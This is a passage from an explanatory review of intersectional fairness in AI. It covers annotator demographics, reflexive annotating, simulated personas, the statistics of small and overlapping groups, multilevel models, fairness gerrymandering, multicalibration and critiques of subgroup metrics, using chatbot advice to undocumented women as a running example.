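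These combined effects support the intersectional view that one label can change what another means, but many are unreliable. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

The method of analysis can also affect whether a study finds demographic differences. Earlier researchers found differences by gender and age in one dataset, but Maurer and colleagues found no separate effect of either in the same data. The later study gave each annotator an individual baseline, which may explain the disagreement. If ten older people rate 50 texts each and three of them are very harsh, treating all 500 ratings as independent may produce an apparent age difference that is due to those three people.

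Xu and colleagues found that demographics can help predict ratings if a model has the right structure. Their model uses different parts of its network depending on the annotator's demographic labels. On toxic comments, it predicted ratings better than every rival for all the demographic groups they examined. On the DICES safety ratings, it did worse than the simpler kind of model Orlikowski and colleagues used. Their model also received the annotator's identity, and between 40 and 92 percent of annotators, depending on the dataset, appeared in both the training and test data, so it may have relied partly on recognizing individual annotators. That explanation is least convincing for the toxic comments, where the overlap was lowest and the model did best.

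Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that earlier work used too few labels at once. Their model combines many, including education, politics and sexuality. On hate speech, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model given only the text. But the text-only model was trained on majority votes, which put it at a disadvantage in predicting individuals' judgments. When Zhang and Çöltekin changed the software that turns text into numbers, the gain on hate speech fell from 0.31 to about 0.01, while a gain of 0.03 to 0.04 remained on toxic comments. Nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test had also appeared in training, so the model could have used their label combinations to identify them individually. The results for toxic comments are better evidence that using more labels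 helps, though only a little.

### When a label predicts the rating but misses the reason

A developer can also learn too little from a label that predicts ratings well. If every undocumented woman on a panel marked the advice to call the police as unsafe, the developer still would not know what they feared or how to change the advice.

If a demographic label predicts people's ratings poorly, the company can look for a better predictor, such as their earlier ratings or attitudes. If the label predicts well but the reasons for the ratings are missing, the company has to ask people why they rated as they did, because a more accurate model won't explain it.

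A group may have a standpoint even if its demographic label predicts ratings poorly. People work out a standpoint together, so many members of a group may not hold it, and those who do may be too few to change the group's average. A panel of women who have never discussed immigration enforcement could rate replies much as everyone else does, even if a local organization of undocumented women has analyzed its dangers in detail. But someone could use this argument to explain away any negative result, so a claim that a group sees a chatbot's advice differently still needs evidence, such as interviews or the work of the group's own organizations.

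### Asking annotators where a judgment comes from

Arzberger and colleagues tried to record the connection between people's social positions and their judgments at the time of judging. In a January 2026 study, 30 online workers first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. They highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the parts of their identity that felt relevant, and explained why. Five later gave interviews of about an hour. The researchers call this method reflexive annotating.

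The workers' tags and comments provided information that a fixed label could not. One Black woman tagged a passage in the job advertisement with her gender and one in the beauty advertisement with her ethnicity. Another first described the job as "very fair", then noticed that requiring native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly. Some workers wrote that they found it hard to judge kinds of discrimination they had not experienced. A developer could consider these comments when deciding how much weight to give a rating.

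The explanations were more useful than the tags. The woman who reconsidered the job advertisement also wrote that luxury products might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but she tagged that passage with gender instead of class. A company that kept only the tags, because they are easier to count, would have recorded the wrong reason. Some explanations, however, were too short to interpret, such as one from a worker who highlighted the word "exclusive" and wrote only that the text used it.

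The task could also be unpleasant. One man found it emotional to think about his childhood, a White woman felt guilty about her advantages, and another woman hesitated to give personal information until she felt sure the recruitment platform would not share it. Some workers wrote very little, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to hold back.

Cost also limits the method. The workers took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts and earned £9 an hour. At that pace, the 101,286 ratings in the study by Homan and colleagues would take about 27,000 hours and £243,000 in wages. A real project would cost less per rating because annotators would not repeat the opening exercises for every text, but each rating would still take far longer than clicking "safe" or "unsafe". Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or disputed cases.

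The study can't show how much the prompts changed people's judgments, because it had no comparison group that rated the same texts without them. Some workers may have come up with a connection between their identity and their ratings because the form required one. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers, so it's unknown whether the explanations would improve a chatbot. Because each worker reflected alone, the method recorded individual reasons rather than an analysis that a group had developed together.

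### Simulated group members

A company that can't find enough annotators from a group might ask a language model to answer as one of them. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving four models a demographic description of a person and asking how that person would rate a text. On three of five tasks, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, came closer to people's real ratings than a rule that always guessed the average rating. The rule did better on the other two, politeness and doctors' communication with patients. On the communication task, the model's average error was 1.02 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.87 for the rule.

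Average error doesn't reveal whether a model reproduces the range of opinion within a group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who found that chat models given a demographic description tend to put most of their probability on a single answer. Suppose 45 percent of undocumented women would mark the advice to call the police as unsafe. A model that always gives the group's most common answer would mark it safe every time, even if the company simulated a thousand undocumented women.

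Models may also get the typical member wrong. In another study that Orlikowski and colleagues cite, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that for some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members said about themselves. A simulated undocumented woman could repeat what citizens assume about undocumented women, and the company would record those assumptions as her opinion.

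Xu and colleagues also added simulated ratings to their own model's training data. This helped with offensiveness and safety, but brought little or no benefit for politeness and none for doctors' communication. Ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than ratings from personas chosen to represent contrasting views, so the gains may have come from more data rather than more perspectives.

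A company also cannot rely on a model's confidence to decide when to consult people. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on content moderation and looked at cases where a model chose a label that no human annotator had given the text. In those cases, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. All four also diverged from some demographic groups more than from others.

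These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate people better. But a simulated panel still depends on what the model has learned from text. If few undocumented women have written about what happens when they call the police in a particular city, asking the model to play one of them will not supply the missing facts.

### A model's position instead of its bias

Annotators' demographic labels describe only some of the people who shape a chatbot. In *From Bias to Positionality* (November 2026), Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues proposed describing the position a language model seems to speak from, instead of asking how biased it is. Bias is a departure from a standard, and some systems have an obvious standard. For example, software that guesses gender from a face is either right or wrong. But people don't agree on a correct answer for much of what a chatbot writes,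 so calling it biased doesn't specify what it should have said.

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a model's position as built up in layers, including the text it learned from, its later training, the deployer's instructions, the product around it and the current conversation. They distinguish between the positions of a model's creators, the behavior the creators intend and what the model actually does. They don't claim that models are people or have lived experience.

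Thinking in layers could stop a company from assuming that a diverse panel of annotators guarantees a diverse chatbot. The panel influences one layer, and another layer can undo its work. If undocumented women persuade the company to add a warning about deportation, a business that builds the chatbot into its own product could still limit replies to one sentence, which could cut the warning.

The evidence on simulated group members counts against a more hopeful view, which the proposal also answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues attribute this view to a writer named Neuman, who argues that language models can take a moral standpoint unavailable to any one person because they contain many social identities without living any of them. But a model that gives each group one typical answer, sometimes an outsider's, has not combined the views of the people in those groups.

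But the word "bias" has a practical advantage, because it implies that something has gone wrong and encourages people to measure it. A company could publish a careful statement of its chatbot's position while the chatbot goes on giving dangerous advice. The company can test some of that advice against a clear standard, such as whether a woman who follows it is likely to end up in deportation proceedings, and it should do so whichever word it prefers.

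## How fast groups multiply and when the data runs out

An auditor can send a chatbot any number of invented questions, but needs records from real people to learn how well it serves them or what they think of its replies. Each label a company adds divides those records among more groups.

### Counting the groups

With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^n full combinations, so three attributes make 8 groups and ten make 1,024. A company may also care about partial combinations, such as disabled women of any race. Each attribute can then be yes, no or unspecified, which makes 3^n − 1 groups, excluding the group that contains everybody. Ten attributes then make 59,048 groups.

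Many attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, imagine a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

Adding four age bands would raise the total to 10,368. Even without age, 10,000 audit records would provide only about four people per group.

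That average assumes groups of equal size, but real groups are very uneven. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients and divided it by gender, age and race or ethnicity. An even split would have put 156 patients in each of the 32 groups. The sample had 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients.

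### How far off a small group's result can be

Suppose a chatbot tells people whether they qualify for public benefits, and 70 percent of its answers to one group are correct. Another sample from the same group would probably give a different figure, just by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues use a standard formula for the margin of error, in which m is the observed accuracy and n is the number of people:

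margin = 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

The number 1.64 gives a one-sided 95 percent margin. An auditor who subtracts this margin from the observed accuracy gets a lower limit that will be above the true accuracy only about 5 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 24 points for ten people. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

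The formula fails in the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the chatbot answers her correctly, the observed accuracy is 100 percent and the margin is zero, even though one answer can't establish how accurate the chatbot is for that group. In one dataset that Himmelreich and colleagues analyzed, a group with a single member had an impossible lower limit of minus 11 percent.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a different method for small groups and calculate when a group is too small to show any discrimination. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the difference is statistically significant. If the system rejects 90 percent, a group needs at least 35 members to show that it is worse off, because a fairly treated group of 34 would have every member rejected by chance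 nearly 3 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, if hiring software rejects 99 percent of applicants, a group would need nearly 370 members.

Many auditors ignore sampling error and apply the same fixed limit on gaps to every group. Ferrara and colleagues tried a limit of 10 percentage points on data about American criminal defendants, which they split at random 20 times. One small group's gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, so the result depended on how the data happened to be split. In a separate dataset on income, another group's gap fell below the limit but was statistically clear because the group was large.

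### Testing thousands of groups at once

A test with a 5 percent error rate wrongly flags about one in twenty fairly treated groups. An auditor who tests 2,592 groups should therefore expect about 130 false alarms even if the system treats all of them equally.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 2,592 groups, the rate for each test falls from 5 percent to about 0.002 percent. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5 percent, but the margin grows from 2.4 points to about 6 for a group of 1,000, and to about 60 for a group of ten. Almost no small group could show that the system had harmed it. Himmelreich and colleagues don't work out how to handle overlapping groups. The correction still protects against false alarms when groups overlap, but may be stricter than necessary.

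Chance differences can also mislead developers who try to train a system to be fairer. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes "fairness overfitting", in which a model becomes less accurate overall because its training corrects gaps that were only noise. Its proposed measure counts only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain. If the plausible range for a gap is 4 to 16 points, the gap counts as 4, and if the range includes zero, the gap counts as zero. This would stop developers from correcting noise, but a very small group's gap would usually count as zero even if the system treated the group very badly.

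### Merging groups or finding more people

The easiest remedy is to merge small groups or leave them out. *Health inequities in functional limitation among Mexican older adults*, which divides people into 192 groups, cites advice to exclude any group with five or fewer members. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) sets a minimum of 100 records per group, which leaves its table of combined groups mostly empty.

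Merging groups can hide the people an audit is meant to find. If the chatbot answers correctly for 90 percent of a group of 180 people but only 40 percent of a group of 20, the merged figure is a respectable 85 percent. The single label "Asian" causes the same problem in health research, according to *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity*.

A company can instead oversample, which means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population. To reduce the margin to 5 points at 70 percent accuracy, it would need about 226 people per group. That is feasible for a few groups, but covering all 2,592 would require about 586,000 people. The recruitment method can also skew the sample. Women recruited through a shelter have already sought help, so their experience may differ from that of women who have told nobody.

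Giving a small group's records extra weight is no substitute for collecting more data, because it adds no new people to the sample. Developers can also generate artificial records. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, artificial test data gave more accurate estimates for combined groups than the real test data alone. But artificial records, like simulated annotators, are unlikely to reveal a danger that is missing from the data behind them. Wang and colleagues also object to some uses of artificial data on moral grounds, comparing certain computer-generated alterations of faces to blackface.

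### Borrowing strength from similar groups

A multilevel model uses information about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. Homan and colleagues fitted this kind of model to safety ratings. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, explain the simplest version, which takes a weighted average:

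estimate = R × group's own average + (1 − R) × average across groups

R = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups / n)

R is how much weight the estimate gives the group's own data, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. Suppose the chatbot is right 70 percent of the time on average, and its accuracy for a group typically differs from that average by about 10 points (a variance of 0.01). The variance within groups is 0.21. If the chatbot is right for 30 percent of a group of 1,000, R is 0.98 and the estimate is 31 percent. For a group of ten with the same result, R is 0.32 and the estimate is 57 percent.

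This pull toward the average, called shrinkage, is usually sensible, since three correct answers out of ten may be partly bad luck. But if the chatbot really is right only 30 percent of the time for the group those ten people belong to, the model's estimate leaves out about two-thirds of the shortfall.

A fuller version of the model estimates a separate effect for each attribute, then pulls each group's estimate toward the sum of those effects. A danger that particularly affects undocumented women would appear as a departure from that sum, and the model shrinks such departures most when the data include few of these women. Evans and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority, because the model would then pull that minority's estimates toward the sum more strongly than everyone else's.

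Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, tested several methods on simulated data with 192 groups whose true rates they knew. With 2,000 or 5,000 people (roughly 10 or 26 per group), the multilevel model was the most accurate intersectional method, but it did no better than a plain model that added up the separate effects. With 50,000 people or more, most of the intersectional methods beat the plain model. A company with a small sample may therefore gain little by modeling combinations, even when they matter.

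The choice of method can also change the result a lot. Mahendran and colleagues used real American health data to estimate what percentage of Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line had high blood pressure. The plain model gave 76.5 percent and the multilevel model gave 65.3 percent.

Herlihy and colleagues developed another way to pool data, using both shared attributes and other facts about patients, such as earlier hospital visits. On the diabetes data, this method was much more accurate than treating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Even so, its estimates of how often the system missed patients who later returned to the hospital were too uncertain to compare groups. Herlihy and colleagues warn that this uncertainty is not evidence that the system works equally well for everyone.

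All these models rely on the assumption that data on one group is informative about similar groups, which is not always true. Wang and colleagues trained a model only on Black men and white women and tested it on Black women. It predicted public health coverage about as well as a model whose training data included Black women, but it did worse at predicting travel time to work, though the results were noisy. The test required data on Black women, so a company with little such data can't easily run the same check.

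### The optimist's and pessimist's tests

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a system works well enough for every group, rather than whether it works equally well for all of them. Unlike an earlier approach, theirs doesn't relax the standard for small groups. The auditor sets a minimum, such as 70 percent accuracy, and must then decide what to presume when the data are unclear.

The optimist presumes that the system is fair. The system fails only if some group's accuracy is below the minimum even after the auditor adds the margin of error, so the burden of proof is on whoever says the system is unfair. The pessimist presumes that the system is unfair. The system passes only if every group's accuracy is above the minimum even after the auditor subtracts the margin, so the burden is on whoever says it is fair, usually the developer.

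With a minimum of 70 percent, the tests give these results for four possible groups:

| People in group | Observed accuracy | Range after adding or subtracting the margin | Passes optimist's test | Passes pessimist's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 73–77% | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 66% | 64–68% | No | No |
| 10 | 80% | 59–100% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 50% | 24–76% | Yes | No |

The tests disagree only about the small groups. Under the optimist's test, a developer could benefit from knowing little about a group, since more data might expose a problem. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of 18 public datasets. The optimist's score, the highest minimum a model could pass, generally rose along with the models' accuracy. But collecting data only to test a finished chatbot doesn't make it more accurate, so a developer who does this still has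 an incentive to avoid collecting more.

The pessimist's test gives developers a reason to collect more data, but it can be impossible to pass. If the chatbot were right for exactly 80 percent of the people sampled in every group, the developer would need at least 44 people from each of the 2,592 groups, or about 114,000 in total. Himmelreich and colleagues think the choice of test should depend on the risks. For advice about calling the police, a company could apply the pessimist's test to the few groups for whom a mistake would be most dangerous and disclose that it has too little data on the rest.

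Neither test detects inequality between groups that meet the minimum. A chatbot that was right for 99 percent of citizens and 75 percent of undocumented immigrants could pass both.

### Why more data won't choose the attributes

More data would narrow the margins of error, but the company would still have to decide which attributes to record. A dataset with no column for immigration status can't show that immigration status matters, however many people it covers.

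A huge dataset also makes trivial differences look important. With 500,000 people in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points between left-handed and right-handed users would be statistically significant. A company would still have to decide whether the gap deserved attention, using something like the evidence, structure and purpose rules for when to stop dividing groups.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, count over a thousand groups from just four survey questions, on religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation. They see no clear place to stop, but find too little moral justification for ignoring combinations altogether. Evans and colleagues recommend choosing attributes on both theoretical grounds (which inequalities matter for the population and the outcome) and practical ones (what the survey measured and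 how many people each group would contain). A company that considers only the practical questions will tend to leave out people whom earlier surveys overlooked.

### What data collection costs people in small groups

The people a company has the least data about often risk the most by providing it. If a published table includes a group with one member, anyone who recognizes her can read her answer. If all three members of a group marked a reply unsafe, the table reveals each member's answer. Hiding small groups may not help, because a reader who knows that 40 women took part and 37 were citizens can work out that three were not. An undocumented woman identified this way could be deported as well as embarrassed.

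Members of small groups also have to do more of the work. A company that needs 226 people from a group of 2,000 has to recruit about one in nine of them, and other companies may want the same people. Himmelreich and colleagues say they are not arguing for collecting more data, because privacy also matters.

A company can often learn that a danger exists without measuring how common it is. Suppose one in ten undocumented women in a city knows of a call to the police that led to someone's deportation. If the company interviewed 20 undocumented women from the city, chosen at random, it would have an 88 percent chance of speaking to at least one who knew of such a call. It could then check what the local police do and correct the chatbot's advice, without publishing a table or keeping a list of the women's names.

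## Multicalibration and fairness across many overlapping groups

A company that wants to test 2,592 groups one at a time has to list them first. Two teams of computer scientists independently proposed replacing the list with a rule, such as "any combination of up to four recorded attributes". An algorithm then searches the groups that fit the rule for any that a system treats badly. The groups can overlap, so the same person may count as a woman, as an undocumented immigrant and as an undocumented woman. The company still has to choose the rule, but it doesn't have to guess in advance which group the system treats badly.

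### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a system that looks fair to each group on a short list but treats some combination of those groups very differently, as in the earlier hiring example. In the paper's more extreme case, a system chooses among equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and accepts only the Black men and white women. It passes both single-axis tests because it accepts half of each race and half of each gender. Despite its name, fairness gerrymandering need not be deliberate. Kearns and colleagues found similar problems in models produced by standard training on real data.

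Demanding fairness for every possible group would not work, because any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it makes mistakes about, who may have nothing else in common. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. One kind of rule joins attributes with "and", as in "Black and female and over 40". Another gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose total is above a cutoff. The second kind can define groups with no familiar name, such as people who have at least three of five disadvantages.

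Who can count as a group depends on which attributes are chosen. Kearns and colleagues cite a 2017 ProPublica investigation of Facebook's rules on hate speech. The rules protected any group defined by a combination of attributes on a fixed list. The list included race, sex and religion but not age, so the rules protected white men but not Black children. An algorithm could have searched every combination on that list without checking how the rules affected Black children.

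### A learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues limit how far any group's treatment can differ from the average:

group's share of the population × gap between the group's rate and the overall rate ≤ γ

The rate can be how often the system accepts people or how often it makes a particular kind of mistake, and γ is a small tolerance. If γ is 0.01, the acceptance rate for a group that makes up 10 percent of the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points.

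The constraint includes the group's share because estimates for small groups are unreliable. An auditor can estimate the product of an uncertain gap and a small share much more precisely than the gap itself. As a result, the data needed grows roughly with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. Going from ten yes-or-no attributes to twenty raises the number of full combinations from 1,024 to about a million, but only about doubles the data needed.

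To train a system under this constraint, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs:

1. The learner proposes a classifier, a model that sorts people into two categories, such as accept and reject.
2. The auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it.
3. The learner looks for a classifier that makes few mistakes and also avoids the penalties so far.
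4. The auditor searches again, and the two programs continue until neither can gain much by changing its choice.

At that point the learner is close to the most accurate result that satisfies the constraint. The result is usually a random choice among many classifiers, so two identical applicants could get different decisions.

The auditor's search can be very hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which a program receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a collection of simple rules for predicting the labels. "Agnostic" means that the program can't assume any rule in the collection fits well. "Weak" means that if some rule predicts noticeably better than guessing, the program only has to find one that also beats guessing, perhaps by a smaller margin.

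Suppose hiring software accepts half of all applicants but very few disabled women. Knowing that an applicant is a disabled woman then helps predict that the software will reject her. More generally, an auditor can find a badly treated group by looking for a rule that predicts the system's decisions from protected attributes alone.

Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve this problem on all data, even for groups defined only by joining attributes with "and". An auditor may therefore miss unfairness that is present. On real data, however, common methods such as logistic regression often solve the learning problem well, and when they do, a company can also use them for auditing.

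Kearns and colleagues tried a simplified version of the game on records of 1,994 American communities. The learner predicted which communities were in the top 30 percent for violent crime. The auditor used 18 measures, mostly related to race, to look for groups of communities that the learner wrongly labeled high-crime unusually often or rarely. Always guessing "lower crime" would be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The trained models ranged from about 12 percent error with an unfairness score of 0.025 to about 21 percent error with no unfairness that the auditor could find.

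Even a score of 0.025 would allow a gap of 25 percentage points in how often the model wrongly labeled the low-crime communities in some group, if those communities made up 10 percent of the data. The researchers also measured error and unfairness on the training data, so the results might be worse on new communities.

### Predictions that are right within each group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) starts from calibration, a standard test of predictions. If a lender gives many borrowers a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 percent of them should repay. But a lender can pass this test and still treat people badly. Suppose 30 percent of people in a poor community would repay a loan, and the lender gives everyone there a 30 percent chance. Its predictions are calibrated for the community, but residents who would almost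 certainly repay can't get a loan.

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large, possibly overlapping collection. If the collection includes residents with steady jobs, the lender's predictions have to be right for them too. In symbols, let f(i) be the prediction for person i, p(i) the person's actual probability and α the tolerance. For every group S in the collection and every prediction level v:

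| average of p(i) among people in S with f(i) = v, minus v | ≤ α

The full definition lets predictions miss this standard for a fraction α of each group, because some prediction levels may apply to only a few people.

A weaker standard, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction for each group match the group's actual rate. If everyone in a group has a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan, a lender could predict zero percent for half of them and 100 percent for the other half and still be right on average. Those predictions would be multiaccurate for this group but not multicalibrated, because each one is off by 50 percentage points.

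In *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024) describe such requirements as a bridge between fairness to a few broad groups and fairness to individuals. If each person were a separate group in the collection, multicalibration would require the exact probability for everyone, which nobody can learn from a small sample. In practice, the infinite regress therefore ends at the smallest groups that the rule can describe and the data can support.

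### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed works like this:

1. Give everyone a prediction of 0.5, or start with the predictions of an existing model.
2. Sort the predictions into narrow bands, such as 0.45 to 0.55.
3. Take one group and one band, and compare the average prediction with the actual rate. Skip any combination with too few people.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift those people's predictions by the difference, keeping them between 0 and 1.
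5. Repeat for the other groups and bands until none needs correcting.

Since the groups overlap, correcting the predictions for women may make those for undocumented people worse, and the algorithm has to go back and check. It can't go round in circles forever, because every correction reduces the total error. Suppose the algorithm finds a group and band with an average prediction of 0.5 and an actual rate of 0.7, and these people make up 4 percent of the population. Correcting their predictions lowers the average squared error for the whole population by:

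0.04 × (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.0016

If every prediction starts at 0.5, the average squared error starts at 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. The algorithm could therefore make at most 156 corrections of this size. Smaller corrections would take longer, but the algorithm ignores very small groups and gaps, so it must eventually stop.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate actual rates from a sample. Checking the same sample again and again could lead it to fit chance patterns, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add random noise to the checks, a technique from research on data privacy. They prove that the algorithm needs no more than a certain amount of data, which is roughly proportional to:

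log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Increasing the collection from 2,592 groups to 6.7 million only doubles the data needed. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data needed by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. A company can therefore add many more groups much more easily than it can cover smaller groups or make its predictions more precise.

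Later methods may need less data, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a minimum for every learning method, even when the collection has relatively few groups.

The number of groups matters much more for computing time. The basic algorithm checks every group, so searching a thousand times as many groups takes about a thousand times as long. A company can avoid this only if it has a program that solves the weak agnostic learning problem for its collection, the same problem the auditor faces.

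Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, point out that the data needed for full multicalibration also grows exponentially with the number of possible labels, so a five-point safety scale would require far more data than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". They propose intermediate requirements that need much less data and still prevent overconfident predictions about any group in the collection.

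### When multicalibration improves on ordinary training

In the crime experiment, fairer models made more mistakes, but in theory multicalibration adds almost no error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a company can make any model's predictions multicalibrated while raising the average squared error by less than six times the tolerance. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, the predictions become more accurate.

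The two methods differ because accurate predictions can produce unequal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20 percent chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Yet on days that stayed dry, the forecast chance of rain was 80 percent in the first city and only 20 percent in the second. Equalizing the forecasts for dry days would make them less accurate.

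Corrections that are guaranteed to do little harm may still not help. If ordinary training already produces accurate probabilities for everyone, the algorithm will find nothing to fix. Gopalan and colleagues note that a standard regression with a separate term for each group is already multiaccurate. The extra procedure is most useful when training did not adequately account for some groups, or when a model's errors within a group cancel out on average.

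In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (October 2026), Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata found errors that canceled out in this way. They adjusted scores that estimate how likely a language model's answer is to be correct, without changing the model itself. The groups were sets of questions and answers, not people. Earlier researchers had calibrated such scores by topic, so that a score of 75 percent meant about the same thing in medicine as in history.

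Among computer security answers with topic-calibrated scores between 70 and 80 percent, the average score of 76.1 percent was close to the actual accuracy of 74.7 percent. But accuracy was only 50 percent when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 percent when it did not. A user would have seen nearly the same score in both cases.

Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. On four sets of questions, this reduced the squared error of the scores by between 4.5 and 15 percent compared with calibrating by topic alone. It also reduced the error of scores that predicted whether a reply was unsafe. Adding groups can improve the scores only if the new groups reveal errors that the existing ones hide.

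The main experiments used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and compared several ways of calibrating the same scores: overall, by topic, by features of the reasoning, and by both together. They do not show whether training a better scoring model from the start would have worked as well.

A company could use this method on its chatbot's advice about domestic violence. The groups might include prompts about violence at home, prompts that mention immigration status and prompts that fit both descriptions. The company would not need a list of undocumented users. But if a woman doesn't mention her status, no rule based on her prompt can put her in the right group.

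### A lower standard for small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues object that Kearns and colleagues' constraint sets a lower standard for small groups. If one group is a tenth the size of another, the system can treat it ten times worse, as measured by the gap, and still pass. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population has no protection. Such a group can still be large, since half a percent of 100 million users is 500,000 people.

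They also argue that the constraint can penalize a company for collecting more data. Suppose a system is right for 85 percent of people overall but only 15 percent of one group, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the system passes with any tolerance above 0.007. If the company collects more data and the group grows to 20 percent, the system passes only with a tolerance above 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.05, the same system would pass before the company collected the extra data and fail afterward.

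The company can solve the second problem fairly simply by using the group's share of the population it serves instead of its share of the dataset. Recruiting more people from the group would then not change the result. The lower standard for small groups would remain. Kearns and colleagues consider some allowance of this kind statistically necessary, and the margins of error for small groups support that view. But an auditor could report that the data on a group are too limited to judge, which is more honest than declaring the system fair.

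Whether the same criticism applies to multicalibration depends on the definition. The original definition applies the same tolerance to every group above a minimum size and guarantees nothing for smaller groups. Gopalan and colleagues average errors over the whole population, so errors in small groups count for less. Fedorova and colleagues divide the permitted squared error by the group's share of the population, which also allows larger errors in small groups. The table shows the largest gap each rule would permit under illustrative tolerances.

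| Group's share of the population | Kearns and colleagues, tolerance 0.01 | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, tolerance 0.05, minimum share 5% | Fedorova and colleagues, tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 5 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 100 points | No guarantee | 32 points |

The first column shows the gap between a group and the whole population, while the others show gaps between predictions and actual rates (for the last column, a typical gap across prediction levels). None of the three rules gives much protection to a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. A company that calls its system multicalibrated should therefore publish the definition it used, the tolerance and any minimum group size.

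### Kong's critique of fairness metrics

Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color*, objects to measuring intersectional fairness by comparing subgroups. She first argues that researchers study combinations of attributes when they should study combinations of oppressions. Face-recognition software may do badly on Black women because its training data include few of them. She traces that shortage to the assumptions of the people who collect the images, the lack of diversity in technology companies and the weak position of low-paid data workers. Dividing the results into finer groups does not reveal these causes. Ovalle and colleagues took up her point in their review of papers on AI fairness.

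Her second complaint is that researchers face the infinite regress if they demand equal treatment for every possible subgroup, and have to choose which groups matter if they stop earlier. Just 30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion groups. Kearns and colleagues require groups to be large and simple to define, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require groups that a computer can identify efficiently. Kong thinks both approaches bring fairness gerrymandering back in another form. Oppression can itself make a group scarce in the data, so these limits may exclude the people who most need protection.

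She also rejects the suggestion that researchers consider only legally protected attributes, because the law once left out sexual orientation and gender identity. She points to the airport scanners, where no statistical test could have shown that being nonbinary mattered because the system had no such category.

Kong is right that somebody still has to choose, but a search over a rich collection is much less arbitrary than a short list. It can find a badly treated group that nobody had thought of, and the groups in multicalibration don't have to be defined by protected attributes. A company can publish its rule and minimum size so that critics can ask for another attribute or a lower minimum. This doesn't help people the company has no way of describing, such as the nonbinary passengers.

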